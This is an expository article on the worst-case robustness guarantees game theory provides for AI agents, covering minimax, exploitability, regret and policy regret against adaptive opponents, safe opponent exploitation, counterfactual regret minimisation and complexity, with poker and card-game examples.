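# Limits on robustness guarantees for AI agents facing adaptive adversaries

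## Games, strategies and what a worst-case guarantee promises

A robustness guarantee for an AI agent is a lower bound on how well the agent does against opponents that try to make it fail. Game theory gives such guarantees an exact form. Much of the evidence on whether agents meet them comes from poker, Go and other games, where researchers can count wins and losses and train an opponent solely to beat one agent. Playing well on average does not make an agent safe against every opponent, because it can beat nearly everyone it meets and still lose heavily to an opponent built to defeat it.

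The program ByteRL won the 2022 competition in Legends of Code and Magic, a two-player card game made for AI research, and beat a top-10 Chinese player of the commercial card game Hearthstone. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, trained a neural network to defeat it at Legends of Code and Magic. They first trained the network to copy ByteRL's moves from more than 125,000 matches that ByteRL played against itself. They then trained it further against ByteRL by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for winning), and it reached a win rate of 90.4%. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, repeated the attack and reached a win rate of 90.1%, with a peak of 97.0%.

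Rubin also built a second agent, which looks ahead during play and was about level with ByteRL in direct matches (50.5%). The same kind of attack won only 61.9% of games against it. The comparison is a little uneven, because the second agent knew its opponent's deck while under attack but not in the direct matches. Knowing the deck raised its win rate in direct play by about nine points, so this is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points.

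### Strategies, information sets and best responses

In game theory, a game consists of players, the positions they can reach, the actions open to them in each position, and a payoff to each player at the end. Game theory treats random events, such as dice rolls and card shuffles, as moves by a "chance player" with fixed probabilities. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a single number describes the result for both. The expression u(x, y) denotes the first player's expected payoff when that player follows strategy x and the opponent follows strategy y. The opponent's expected payoff is then −u(x, y).

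Players often cannot see the whole position. A poker player sees the bets, the shared cards and its own cards. Positions that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards form an information set. They look the same to the player, who must therefore act the same way in all of them. A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, gives the probability of each action at every information set. Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with a six-card deck, has 936 information sets according to *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling opponents, and a complete strategy for it fits in a lookup table. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure on a smaller scale. One player can move first without changing the game if the other cannot see the move, because the positions after rock, paper and scissors then form one information set for the second player.

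A best response to x is a strategy that earns the opponent the most when x is held fixed. At least one best response is always "pure", meaning it uses no randomness, because a random mix of pure strategies earns an average of what they earn individually, and an average cannot exceed the best of them.

### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe even when the opponent knows it

Suppose the first player has to announce its strategy, and the opponent may choose a reply afterwards. The announcement covers the probabilities only; chance picks the actual move later. The opponent will reply with a best response, so the first player should announce the strategy whose worst result is the least bad. That secures

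max over x of min over y of u(x, y).

If the opponent has to announce instead, the first player ends up with

min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

Choosing second can only help, so the second quantity is at least as large. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, which shows that the two are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Their common value is the game value, V. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) presents the theorem as showing that it makes no difference whether a player goes first or second. Some games with infinitely many pure strategies have no value.

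Roughgarden's proof treats the announcing player's problem as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The player looks for probabilities x and the largest number v such that x earns at least v against each of the opponent's pure strategies. Checking pure strategies is enough because the opponent always has a pure best response. The opponent's problem is a mirror-image program, called the "dual" of the first, and by a standard theorem a linear program and its dual have the same optimum. Solving the first program therefore gives both V and a strategy that secures it.

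A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (x, y) from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The definition mentions no worst case, yet in two-player zero-sum games it leads to the same strategies. The thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the short argument. In an equilibrium y is a best response to x, so the first player is already getting the worst that x can bring. If some other strategy had a better worst case, the first player would do better against y by switching to it, and the pair would not have been an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy x therefore satisfies

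u(x, y) ≥ V for every y.

The inequality holds for every y, so it covers even an opponent who has read the agent's code and knows every probability in x. That opponent can reduce the agent's expected payoff to V but no lower. If there are several equilibria, the players don't need to agree on one. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

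### Rock-paper-scissors worked through

Let a win count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An agent that plays rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s earns, per round:

- p − s against an opponent who always plays rock,
- s − r against one who always plays paper,
- r − p against one who always plays scissors.

These three numbers add up to zero whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is zero or negative, and no strategy can guarantee more than 0. Guaranteeing 0 requires all three to be zero, which happens only when r = p = s = 1/3. The game value is therefore 0, and the uniform strategy is the only one that guarantees it.

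Now take an agent that plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Against constant paper it loses 40% of rounds and wins 30%, a loss of 0.1 per round, and no other opponent does better against it. Exploitability measures this shortfall:

E(x) = V − min over y of u(x, y).

Here it is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1.

| Agent's strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
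|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The uniform strategy is safe, but it can't profit from an opponent's mistakes. It earns nothing on average against a player who always plays scissors, while the 40-30-30 strategy earns 0.1 per round. Constant paper, the best response to the 40-30-30 strategy, is itself as exploitable as a strategy can be. In more complex games, an equilibrium strategy often does profit from an opponent's mistakes, but it is guaranteed only V.

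Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, ran almost this experiment with a language model. The model played 100-game matches against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, which saw the full history of moves while the model did not. The model lost consistently when it chose freely. Telling it to choose at random helped, but its moves still had patterns that the programs could exploit. When prompted to write out a random string first and derive its move from that, the model kept its average score close to zero, which is the most that uniform play guarantees.

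The guarantee depends on the probabilities with which an agent actually plays each action, so calculating the right ones is not enough. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six current models a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Foster raised the matching player's prize for one of the two matches. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each action half the time. With reasoning switched on and no source of random numbers, the models picked the action with the larger prize in 95 to 99.7% of replies when the prize was highest. Foster read 16 replies from one of the models, Gemma 4, and in all 16 it calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action.

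A random number generator helped the models that used it. Even so, an opponent fitted to half of each model's replies and tested on the other half earned about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Its gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna was indistinguishable from zero. These percentages measure the same weakness as exploitability, but they are not exploitability in the strict sense because the game is no longer zero-sum with the raised prizes.

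### Reading an exploitability figure

For two-player games, some researchers report the sum of the two strategies' shortfalls, while others report the average. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the sum. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games research, calls the sum NashConv and reserves "exploitability" for the sum divided by the number of players. If both players use the 40-30-30 strategy, the sum is 0.2 and the average is 0.1. If one of them switches to uniform play, the sum falls to 0.1 and the average to 0.05, although the other player's strategy is just as flawed as before. Units also vary. Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, average over the players and express the result as a fraction of the pot.

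Adding the two shortfalls cancels V, so the sum can be calculated from the two best responses without solving the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used it in *Approximate Exploitability* to show how much direct matches can understate an agent's exploitability. They trained an agent for Leduc hold'em with a general-purpose reinforcement-learning method and matched it against a strategy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 per hand. Its NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per player, so an opponent fitted to it would have won more than three times as much as the near-equilibrium one did. By NashConv, the agent was slightly worse than one acting at random, which scored 4.74.

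Researchers cannot compute the exact best response in large games, so they train an attacker instead. The attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. ByteRL lost 90.1% of its games, which is an expected loss of about 0.8 per game when a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Both sides held identical decks and alternated in going first, so the game value is 0 and ByteRL's exploitability in that setting is at least about 0.8. The 61.9% against Rubin's searching agent is also only a minimum, because a better attacker might win more.

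Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. In an example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on the first move. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

### The terms of a guarantee

A worst-case guarantee holds only under specific conditions, and a claim that an agent is "robust" often leaves some of them unstated.

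One condition of a worst-case guarantee is the game assumed, since the minimum in the formula covers only the strategies that the rules allow. Roughgarden mentions a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that uses a very fast camera to win every round of rock-paper-scissors. Uniform play offers no protection against it, because the robot is playing a different game, in which it sees the agent's choice before making its own. The number of players is also part of this condition, since an equilibrium strategy generally loses its guarantee when there are three or more.

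The guarantee also depends on how the payoff is defined. A poker strategy that guarantees an expected number of chips does not guarantee an expected amount of prize money in a tournament, because prizes do not rise in proportion to chips. But the minimum an agent can guarantee itself depends only on its own payoffs. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) uses this fact to apply the minimax theorem to games in which the players' interests partly coincide. The agent treats the other player as if that player wanted only to hurt it, and the resulting zero-sum game has a value that the agent can guarantee. That value may be low, but it does not depend on any guess about what the other player wants.

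The guarantee holds in expectation, over the deal of the cards and both sides' random choices, so a player can still lose through bad luck. Over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a uniform player's total has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so a final score of −10 is unremarkable and doesn't violate the guarantee. The 40-30-30 agent's expected loss against constant paper is also 10 points over 100 rounds, which is hard to distinguish from luck in such a short match. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected loss grows to 1,000 points, while the standard deviation is only about 83. Rubin needed 10,000 games to establish that one version of the searching agent beat ByteRL 51.35% of the time.

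Most of the difficulty lies in which opponents a guarantee covers. The minimax guarantee covers every strategy in the game, while a test against a fixed set of rivals covers only those rivals. Designers can also narrow the class of opponents without meaning to. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs. Adding a component that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc hold'em and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice. Their explanation is that such guesses help against opponents who act as expected but give a deceptive opponent something to manipulate.

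The minimax guarantee holds even against an opponent that changes its play from round to round, as long as the agent keeps to its equilibrium strategy and draws its action afresh each time. This simple argument no longer applies if the agent adjusts its own strategy as it learns. Such an agent needs a different measure, regret, which compares its payoff with that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

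## Opponents that adapt to the agent

How much an opponent can win from an agent depends on what it knows about the agent and when it must choose its moves. An oblivious opponent, the weakest kind, fixes all its moves before the match begins. A reactive opponent chooses each move based on the agent's earlier ones. A querying opponent can also try out moves against a copy of the agent beforehand, as the networks trained to beat ByteRL did. A fully informed opponent knows every probability in the agent's strategy and lacks only the outcome of the next random draw.

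An equilibrium strategy secures the game value V against all four kinds of opponent. Against any other fixed strategy, how soon an opponent finds the best response depends on what it knows. If the agent plays the 40-30-30 strategy in rock-paper-scissors, an oblivious opponent settles on playing paper every time only by luck. A reactive or querying opponent must observe roughly 200 moves before the surplus of rock reaches two standard errors, and a fully informed one needs no observations. Keeping the agent's code secret therefore protects a fixed strategy only temporarily. Any guarantee against a fully informed opponent also holds against a querying one, because queries reveal nothing beyond the strategy, which the fully informed opponent already knows.

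An agent that has no equilibrium strategy, or is meant to score more than V against a weak opponent, has to learn during play. Its learning rule needs some randomness, because an opponent with a copy of a deterministic learner can predict every move and win every round of rock-paper-scissors.

### Regret

Suppose the agent used strategies x₁, …, x_T over T rounds and the opponent used y₁, …, y_T. The agent's regret is

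max over x of Σ u(x, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t),

the amount by which the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have outscored it. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give the example of an opponent who plays rock for the first half of a match and paper for the second. Over 10,000 rounds, constant paper would have earned 5,000 points. Uniform play earns 0 on average, so its regret is 5,000.

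A learning algorithm called EXP3 does much better. It keeps a score for each action, plays high-scoring actions more often, and receives only the payoff of the action it chose. Before updating that action's score, it divides the payoff by the probability of choosing that action, which corrects for receiving fewer payoffs from rarely played actions. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret over T rounds is at most √(7Tk ln k). *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites this bound as valid even when the opponent reacts. Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors run from −1 to 1, which doubles the bound to about 960 points over 10,000 rounds. EXP3 should therefore earn at least 4,040 points in the example.

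Low regret also protects the agent from strong opponents. The fixed strategies in the comparison include an equilibrium strategy, which earns at least V per round. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that the learner can therefore fall short of V by no more than its regret. For EXP3 that is at most about 0.1 points per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million, even if the opponent knows the algorithm. The learner needs no equilibrium strategy for this guarantee, and game-solving programs use the same fact by having two such learners play each other.

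### Policy regret

Regret compares what the agent earned with what other actions would have earned against the same opponent moves. A reactive opponent would have moved differently if the agent had, so the comparison is with a match that could not have happened. Arora and colleagues show that an agent can even lower its regret by playing badly. If one action always leads the opponent to make every action worthless in the next round, an agent that keeps repeating it earns almost nothing. Its regret still stops growing, because every alternative in the comparison also earns almost nothing against those moves.

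Their remedy is policy regret, which counts how the opponent would have reacted. Let g_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the agent's payoff in round t, between 0 and 1, which may depend on all its moves so far. Policy regret is

max over a of Σ g_t(a, …, a) − E[Σ g_t(a₁, …, a_t)].

The first sum covers a replay of the whole match in which the agent chooses a from the start. Against an oblivious opponent, the two kinds of regret are equal.

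No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent that remembers every earlier round. Take any learner and an action that it plays first with probability p > 0. The opponent gives a reward of 1 in the first round. If the agent opened with that action, every later reward is 0. Otherwise, every later reward is 1. The first action therefore settles all later rewards before the learner has any evidence to learn from. Over T rounds, an agent that always plays a different action collects T, while the learner's expected total is p(T − 1) lower. With three actions, at least one has p of 1/3 or more, so an opponent that targets it makes the learner lose at least 3,333 points in expectation over 10,000 rounds. Ordinary regret is still zero, because all actions earn the same reward in any given round.

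The proof assumes unlimited memory and an opponent that knows how the agent is likely to start. An opponent that knows the whole algorithm can attack in other ways. Arora and colleagues describe one that runs its own copy of EXP3 and gives an action a lower reward when EXP3 is more likely to choose it. EXP3 moves towards choosing all actions with equal probability. With three actions, it loses about a third of a point per round, while an agent that always chose the same action would lose almost nothing.

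*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and treats ordinary regret as having no natural interpretation against adaptive opponents. That is too strong for zero-sum games, where low regret still keeps the agent's payoff from falling far below V. But low regret does not guarantee that the agent takes opportunities to earn more. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent identifies the move the agent is least likely to open with. If the agent opens with that move, the opponent plays the losing reply to it in every later round. Otherwise, the opponent plays uniformly at random. The agent never has to fall below the game value of 0, but on average it misses at least two thirds of what it would have earned by always playing that move.

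### What a limited memory restores

Sublinear policy regret (a total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds) becomes possible if the opponent reacts only to the agent's last m moves. Arora and colleagues divide the match into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The agent plays one action throughout a block and passes the average result to an ordinary learner such as EXP3, which treats the block as a single round. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect the agent's behaviour in the previous one. If the learner's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), policy regret is at most

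τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks mean fewer rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous block, but they also give the learner fewer blocks to learn from. For EXP3, the best block length is proportional to T^(1/3), which makes policy regret grow as T^(2/3). Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, cite a later proof that no algorithm can improve on this rate if its only feedback is its own payoffs.

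The bound depends strongly on m, which the rate does not show. With three actions and a million rounds, the formula gives blocks of 35 rounds and a bound of about 57,000 points for an opponent that remembers one move. For one that remembers ten, the bound is about 314,000, only slightly below the 333,333 that the agent can lose to the unforgiving opponent. An agent that knows m can lower this second bound to 116,000 by choosing longer blocks of about 260 rounds.

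| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy earns per round | Low-regret learner earns per round | Learner's policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes its moves in advance | at least V | V minus a term of order 1/√T | shrinks as 1/√T |
| Reacts to the last m moves | at least V | the same | shrinks as 1/T^(1/3) with blocks |
| Reacts to the whole past, with or without queries | at least V | the same | may never shrink |
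| Knows the strategy | at least V | the same | may never shrink |

### Games with many steps

Rock-paper-scissors has one decision per round. In a Markov game, each round, called an episode, has H steps, and at each step both players' actions determine the payoff and the next state. The number of policies grows exponentially with H, and the opponent influences which states the agent can learn about.

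Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied an agent that cannot see its opponent's actions. In their hard case, the agent makes H binary choices and earns the high reward only if all of them follow a hidden code. The opponent's actions scramble the intermediate states, so the agent can learn about the code only from whether it earns the reward. One fixed policy follows the code every time, but finding it is as hard as trying 2^H codes one by one. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number reaches the order of 2^H, which is about a million for 20 steps. This result depends on hiding the opponent's actions and on comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight. When the agent had only to match the game value, Tian and colleagues found an efficient algorithm whose shortfall over K episodes grows as K^(2/3).

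Learning remains hard even when the agent can see the opponent's actions. Liu and colleagues let the opponent draw one of H simple policies at random in each episode without revealing which. The agent has to infer the policy from the opponent's moves, and its regret over K episodes is at least of order min(K, 2^H)/H. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret against the best policy that looks only at the current state falls to order √K. However, even an agent that knows the rules and the short list of possible opponent policies cannot achieve low regret in polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

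Both papers use ordinary regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora instead use policy regret, with an opponent that sees the agent's policy for an episode before choosing its reply. An opponent with unlimited memory again makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, T. In a Markov game, however, limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to prevent this. An opponent that follows one unchanging rule and looks only at the current policy can still impose a regret of order min(T, A^(HS)), where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and H the number of steps per episode. Two actions, four states and five steps already give about a million policies. The bound holds because the opponent can respond to two almost identical policies in unrelated ways, so the agent has to try every policy.

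They recover a rate of √T by assuming that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two of the agent's policies agree at some state and step, the opponent acts the same way there against both. They defend this as natural for a self-interested opponent, but an opponent that plans ahead can violate it. Suppose the opponent's first move decides which of two rooms the players enter, and the agent changes its behaviour in only one of them. A best-responding opponent may now choose a different room, even though the agent's first step has not changed. The assumption therefore excludes some of the most capable opponents as well as erratic ones.

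### Partners who adapt

An opponent can defeat a learner without being hostile. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) begins with a game in which two players score 2 if they choose the same one of two options and 0 if they choose different ones. The partner also has a safe action that always gives 1. One possible partner cooperates on the first option until the learner deviates, then plays safe forever, much like the unforgiving opponent. Another does the same with the second option. A learner that does not know which partner it has can do no better than choose between the options at random, which gives it an average of 1.5 instead of the 2 it could have scored.

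They then considered only "open-ended" partners, which may react to anything, provided that if the learner commits to an action for good, the learner's long-run average payoff is the same whatever happened before. In a game with N options that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, every learning algorithm still has some open-ended partner against which it earns less than the best fixed action would have. The average shortfall is at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round, or 0.32 with ten options.

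The proof tailors the partner to the learner. If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner moves at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, then rewards only the action the learner was least likely to settle on. If the learner never stops switching, the partner moves at random for longer than the learner is likely to stay with an action, and only then matches it. The learner therefore almost never sees the reward for staying with an action. Combining the two constructions covers learners that might do either.

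The result depends on the partner being allowed to take any length of time to respond. Some learners do have guarantees if a fixed trial period is always long enough to judge an action. That assumption excludes some ordinary partners, such as one that plays a best response to the learner's average past behaviour. After n rounds of one action, such a partner needs more than n rounds of another before it changes its response. But a partner that sabotages one particular learner is not typical either, and for some learners no computer program could carry out the sabotaging partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with all computable open-ended partners. They propose assuming instead that partners adapt rationally.

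### Exploiting weak opponents safely

Safe exploitation means deviating from an equilibrium strategy to gain more from a weak opponent while capping the possible loss. In earlier work, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the game value. They disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a method that relies on gifts. An opponent makes a gift when its strategy is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent, which lets the agent earn more than the game's value V without risk. The agent keeps a running total of gifts and departs from equilibrium only as far as that total covers its possible losses. In one version, the agent waits until the total covers the possible loss from a full best response to its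 model of the opponent.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors may also forfeit a round, which gives the agent one point. After one forfeit, an agent that has played uniformly can switch to the 40-30-30 strategy, whose exploitability is 0.1, for ten rounds, or to constant paper for one round, without its expected total falling below 0. An opponent that forfeits to lure the agent into these strategies can therefore expect to win back at most the point it gave away.

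Without the forfeit there are no gifts, because every strategy earns exactly 0 against uniform play. The strict rule then keeps the agent at uniform play even against someone who always chooses scissors. Müller and colleagues avoid this by allowing a small loss over the whole match. Their algorithm mixes the equilibrium strategy with a learner's choices, and in a 10,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors the learner's share starts at about 1/445. Whenever the equilibrium strategy appears to be falling far behind the best alternative, the algorithm doubles the learner's share and restarts the learner. The agent's total expected loss is at most 2 points, however long the match. If the opponent's moves are exploitable and do not react to the agent, the agent's winnings eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This works fully only if the equilibrium uses every action; otherwise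 the agent can exploit the opponent only with the actions that the equilibrium uses.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium, which agents for large games do not have. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace V with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. The method then works with approximate strategies, but it guarantees no more than that worst-case payoff.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the agent calculates how exploitable a strategy is before adopting it. The agent counts the opponent's actions in broad categories and compares their frequencies with those of equilibrium play. Once a difference is statistically significant, it adds the smallest deviation consistent with the data to its model of the opponent. It then finds a hedged counter-strategy by solving a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with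 some probability and otherwise chooses freely. To measure the counter-strategy's exploitability, the agent computes the exact best response to it in the original game. It adopts the counter-strategy only if the exploitability is within a budget, which is 0.15 chips per hand in the main experiment on Leduc hold'em.

A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's profit but cannot raise its exposure above the budget, even if the opponent knows the agent's full strategy. However, the budget applies to each hand, so over 800 hands it permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips, whereas the cap of Müller and colleagues covers the whole match.

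Li and Huang tested the agent against 24 flawed opponents in matches of 800 hands. In the last fifth of each match, it earned an average of 0.209 chips per hand above the game value. This was 6.2 times as much as a rival method that waits for proof of profit and then plays a full best response. It was only 18% of what an agent with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have earned. Playing a best response to the same model half the time earned slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget. A hedged strategy with a fixed weight earned 0.193 and also stayed within the budget, though without a guarantee, so the certificate's main benefit was assurance rather than extra profit.

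The agent also faced opponents designed to trap it. Over 36,000 hands of Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and liar's dice, its expected loss never exceeded the certified figure by more than the solver's numerical tolerance. One opponent in Leduc posed as weak and then switched to a best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the same agent without a budget lost 1.25.

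A lack of evidence was the main limit on the agent's profit. Of 12 opponents that deviated slightly at many decision points, the agent found something to exploit in only 1 after 800 hands and in 7 after 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips per hand. The agent earned nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

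The certificate took about 3 milliseconds to compute in Leduc, but it requires a best-response calculation over the entire game tree, which is feasible only in small games.

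## How hard it is to compute a guarantee against one opponent

In games larger than Leduc hold'em, how hard it is to compute a guarantee depends mostly on what the computer receives as input. It can find an equilibrium strategy fairly efficiently from the whole game tree, with every position and move written out. It may need exponentially more time if it receives only the rules, which may fit on a page, and for some games no algorithm works.

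Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input length n. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory, EXP (or EXPTIME) allows exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Each class includes the ones before it. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) uses the standard definition of completeness, in which a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A problem that meets the second condition is "hard" for the class, even if it is outside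 the class. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. P and EXP provably differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for an EXP-complete problem.

### Solving a game whose tree is written out

The linear program for rock-paper-scissors has one probability for each pure strategy. This approach becomes unworkable in games with many decisions, because a pure strategy fixes an action at every information set. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 2^20, or about a million, pure strategies. If the opponent has as many, the payoff table has about 10^12 entries.

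Game theorists have known since 1992 how to avoid this table and solve such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Both players must have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they have seen or done. The usual linear program now uses the sequence form, which puts weights on sequences of a player's own actions instead of probabilities on whole pure strategies. A sequence's weight is the product of the player's probabilities of taking each action in it. Suppose a poker player bets with probability 0.6 and, if the opponent raises, calls half the time and folds otherwise. The sequence "bet" has weight 0.6, and "bet, call" and "bet, fold" have weight 0.3 each. The player with 20 information sets needs only 41 weights, one for each of the 40 actions and one for the empty sequence, which always has weight 1.

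At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. These constraints are linear. The agent's expected payoff is

Σ over endings z of c(z) · w₁(z) · w₂(z) · u(z),

where c(z) is the probability of the chance events on the way to z, w₁(z) and w₂(z) are the weights of the two players' sequences, and u(z) is the payoff. With the opponent's weights fixed, this expression is linear in the agent's weights, and vice versa. Finding a best response is therefore a linear program, and duality merges it with the agent's own problem into a single linear program of roughly the size of the tree.

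### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Linear programs of this kind become slow well before the tree reaches the size of real poker. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which approaches an equilibrium gradually and handled simplified poker games 100 times larger than earlier methods could. It uses the fact that two low-regret learners playing each other approach equilibrium, and it gives every information set a small learner of its own. Both players start by choosing actions uniformly at random. Each iteration then has four steps:

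1. For every action at every information set, the algorithm calculates the expected payoff of taking that action there, with both players otherwise following their current strategies.
2. It subtracts the payoff of the player's current mix of actions. It multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to this information set if the player did everything possible to reach it. The product is the action's counterfactual regret.
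3. It adds this regret to a running total for the action.
4. In the next iteration, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or uniformly if no total is positive.

The table follows one information set for two iterations, with a probability of 0.1 in the second step.

| Action | Payoff in iteration 1 | Total after iteration 1 | Payoff in iteration 2 | Total after iteration 2 | Probability in iteration 3 |
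|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | −1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Call | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| Raise | +3 | 0.2 | −3 | 0.2 | 1/3 |

The uniform mix earns 1 in the first iteration. Raising is the only action that earns more, so the player always raises in the second iteration. By then the opponent has adapted and raising earns −3, so most of the probability moves to calling. The current strategies can keep swinging like this indefinitely, so CFR outputs each player's average strategy over all iterations.

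Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so it is enough to reduce each one separately. After T iterations, the average regret is at most

Δ · N · √A / √T,

where Δ is the range of payoffs, N the number of the player's information sets and A the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies. Halving the error bound takes four times as many iterations, and one more decimal place takes 100 times as many.

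The largest run by Zinkevich and colleagues was on a simplified version of limit hold'em, the form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It had 1.65 × 10^12 states and 57 million information sets. They sampled the cards in each iteration instead of going through every deal, and completed two billion iterations in under 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind, the larger forced bet, per hand). A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g. The general formula is useless at this scale because, even without sampling, its bound after two billion iterations is more than a thousand times the range of payoffs. Zinkevich and colleagues derived a tighter bound for poker, but they got the 2.2 figure by calculating best responses after the run. They could do this only in the simplified game, and described the calculation as generally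 intractable for full poker.

### Games too large to write down

CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set, so larger games need more memory. In no-limit games, a player may bet almost any whole number of dollars up to everything they have left. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the exact sizes of the two-player games in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Its memory figures assume that the program merges deals that differ only in an irrelevant choice of suits. The paper also proposes a small test game, royal hold'em with two betting rounds and a 20-card deck.

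| Game | States | Information sets | Memory for CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round royal hold'em, $20 per player | 3.3 × 10^11 | 3.1 × 10^9 | 7 gigabytes |
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit hold'em, $2 big blind, $400 per player | 1.4 × 10^51 | 1.4 × 10^48 | 2.4 × 10^24 yottabytes |
| No-limit hold'em, $100 big blind, $20,000 per player | 6.3 × 10^164 | 6.4 × 10^161 | 1.1 × 10^138 yottabytes |

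A yottabyte is a trillion terabytes. Johanson thought that future hardware might be able to handle limit hold'em, but no hardware will ever hold the no-limit tables. In both no-limit games, each player starts with 200 big blinds. The larger game merely allows finer bet sizes, which multiplies the number of states by more than 10^113 but presumably adds very little strategy. Johanson doubted that a player with $20,000 gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet.

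An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree is therefore no help with no-limit hold'em, even though the rules are short. A program given only the rules would have to find the equilibrium without visiting most of the tree.

### When the input is only the rules

A short description can define a huge game. Suppose each player secretly chooses a string of 100 bits, and a small logic circuit calculates the payoff from the two strings. The payoff table has about 10^30 rows and as many columns, but the circuit may have only a few thousand gates. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2008) gave a new proof that computing the exact value of such games is EXP-complete.

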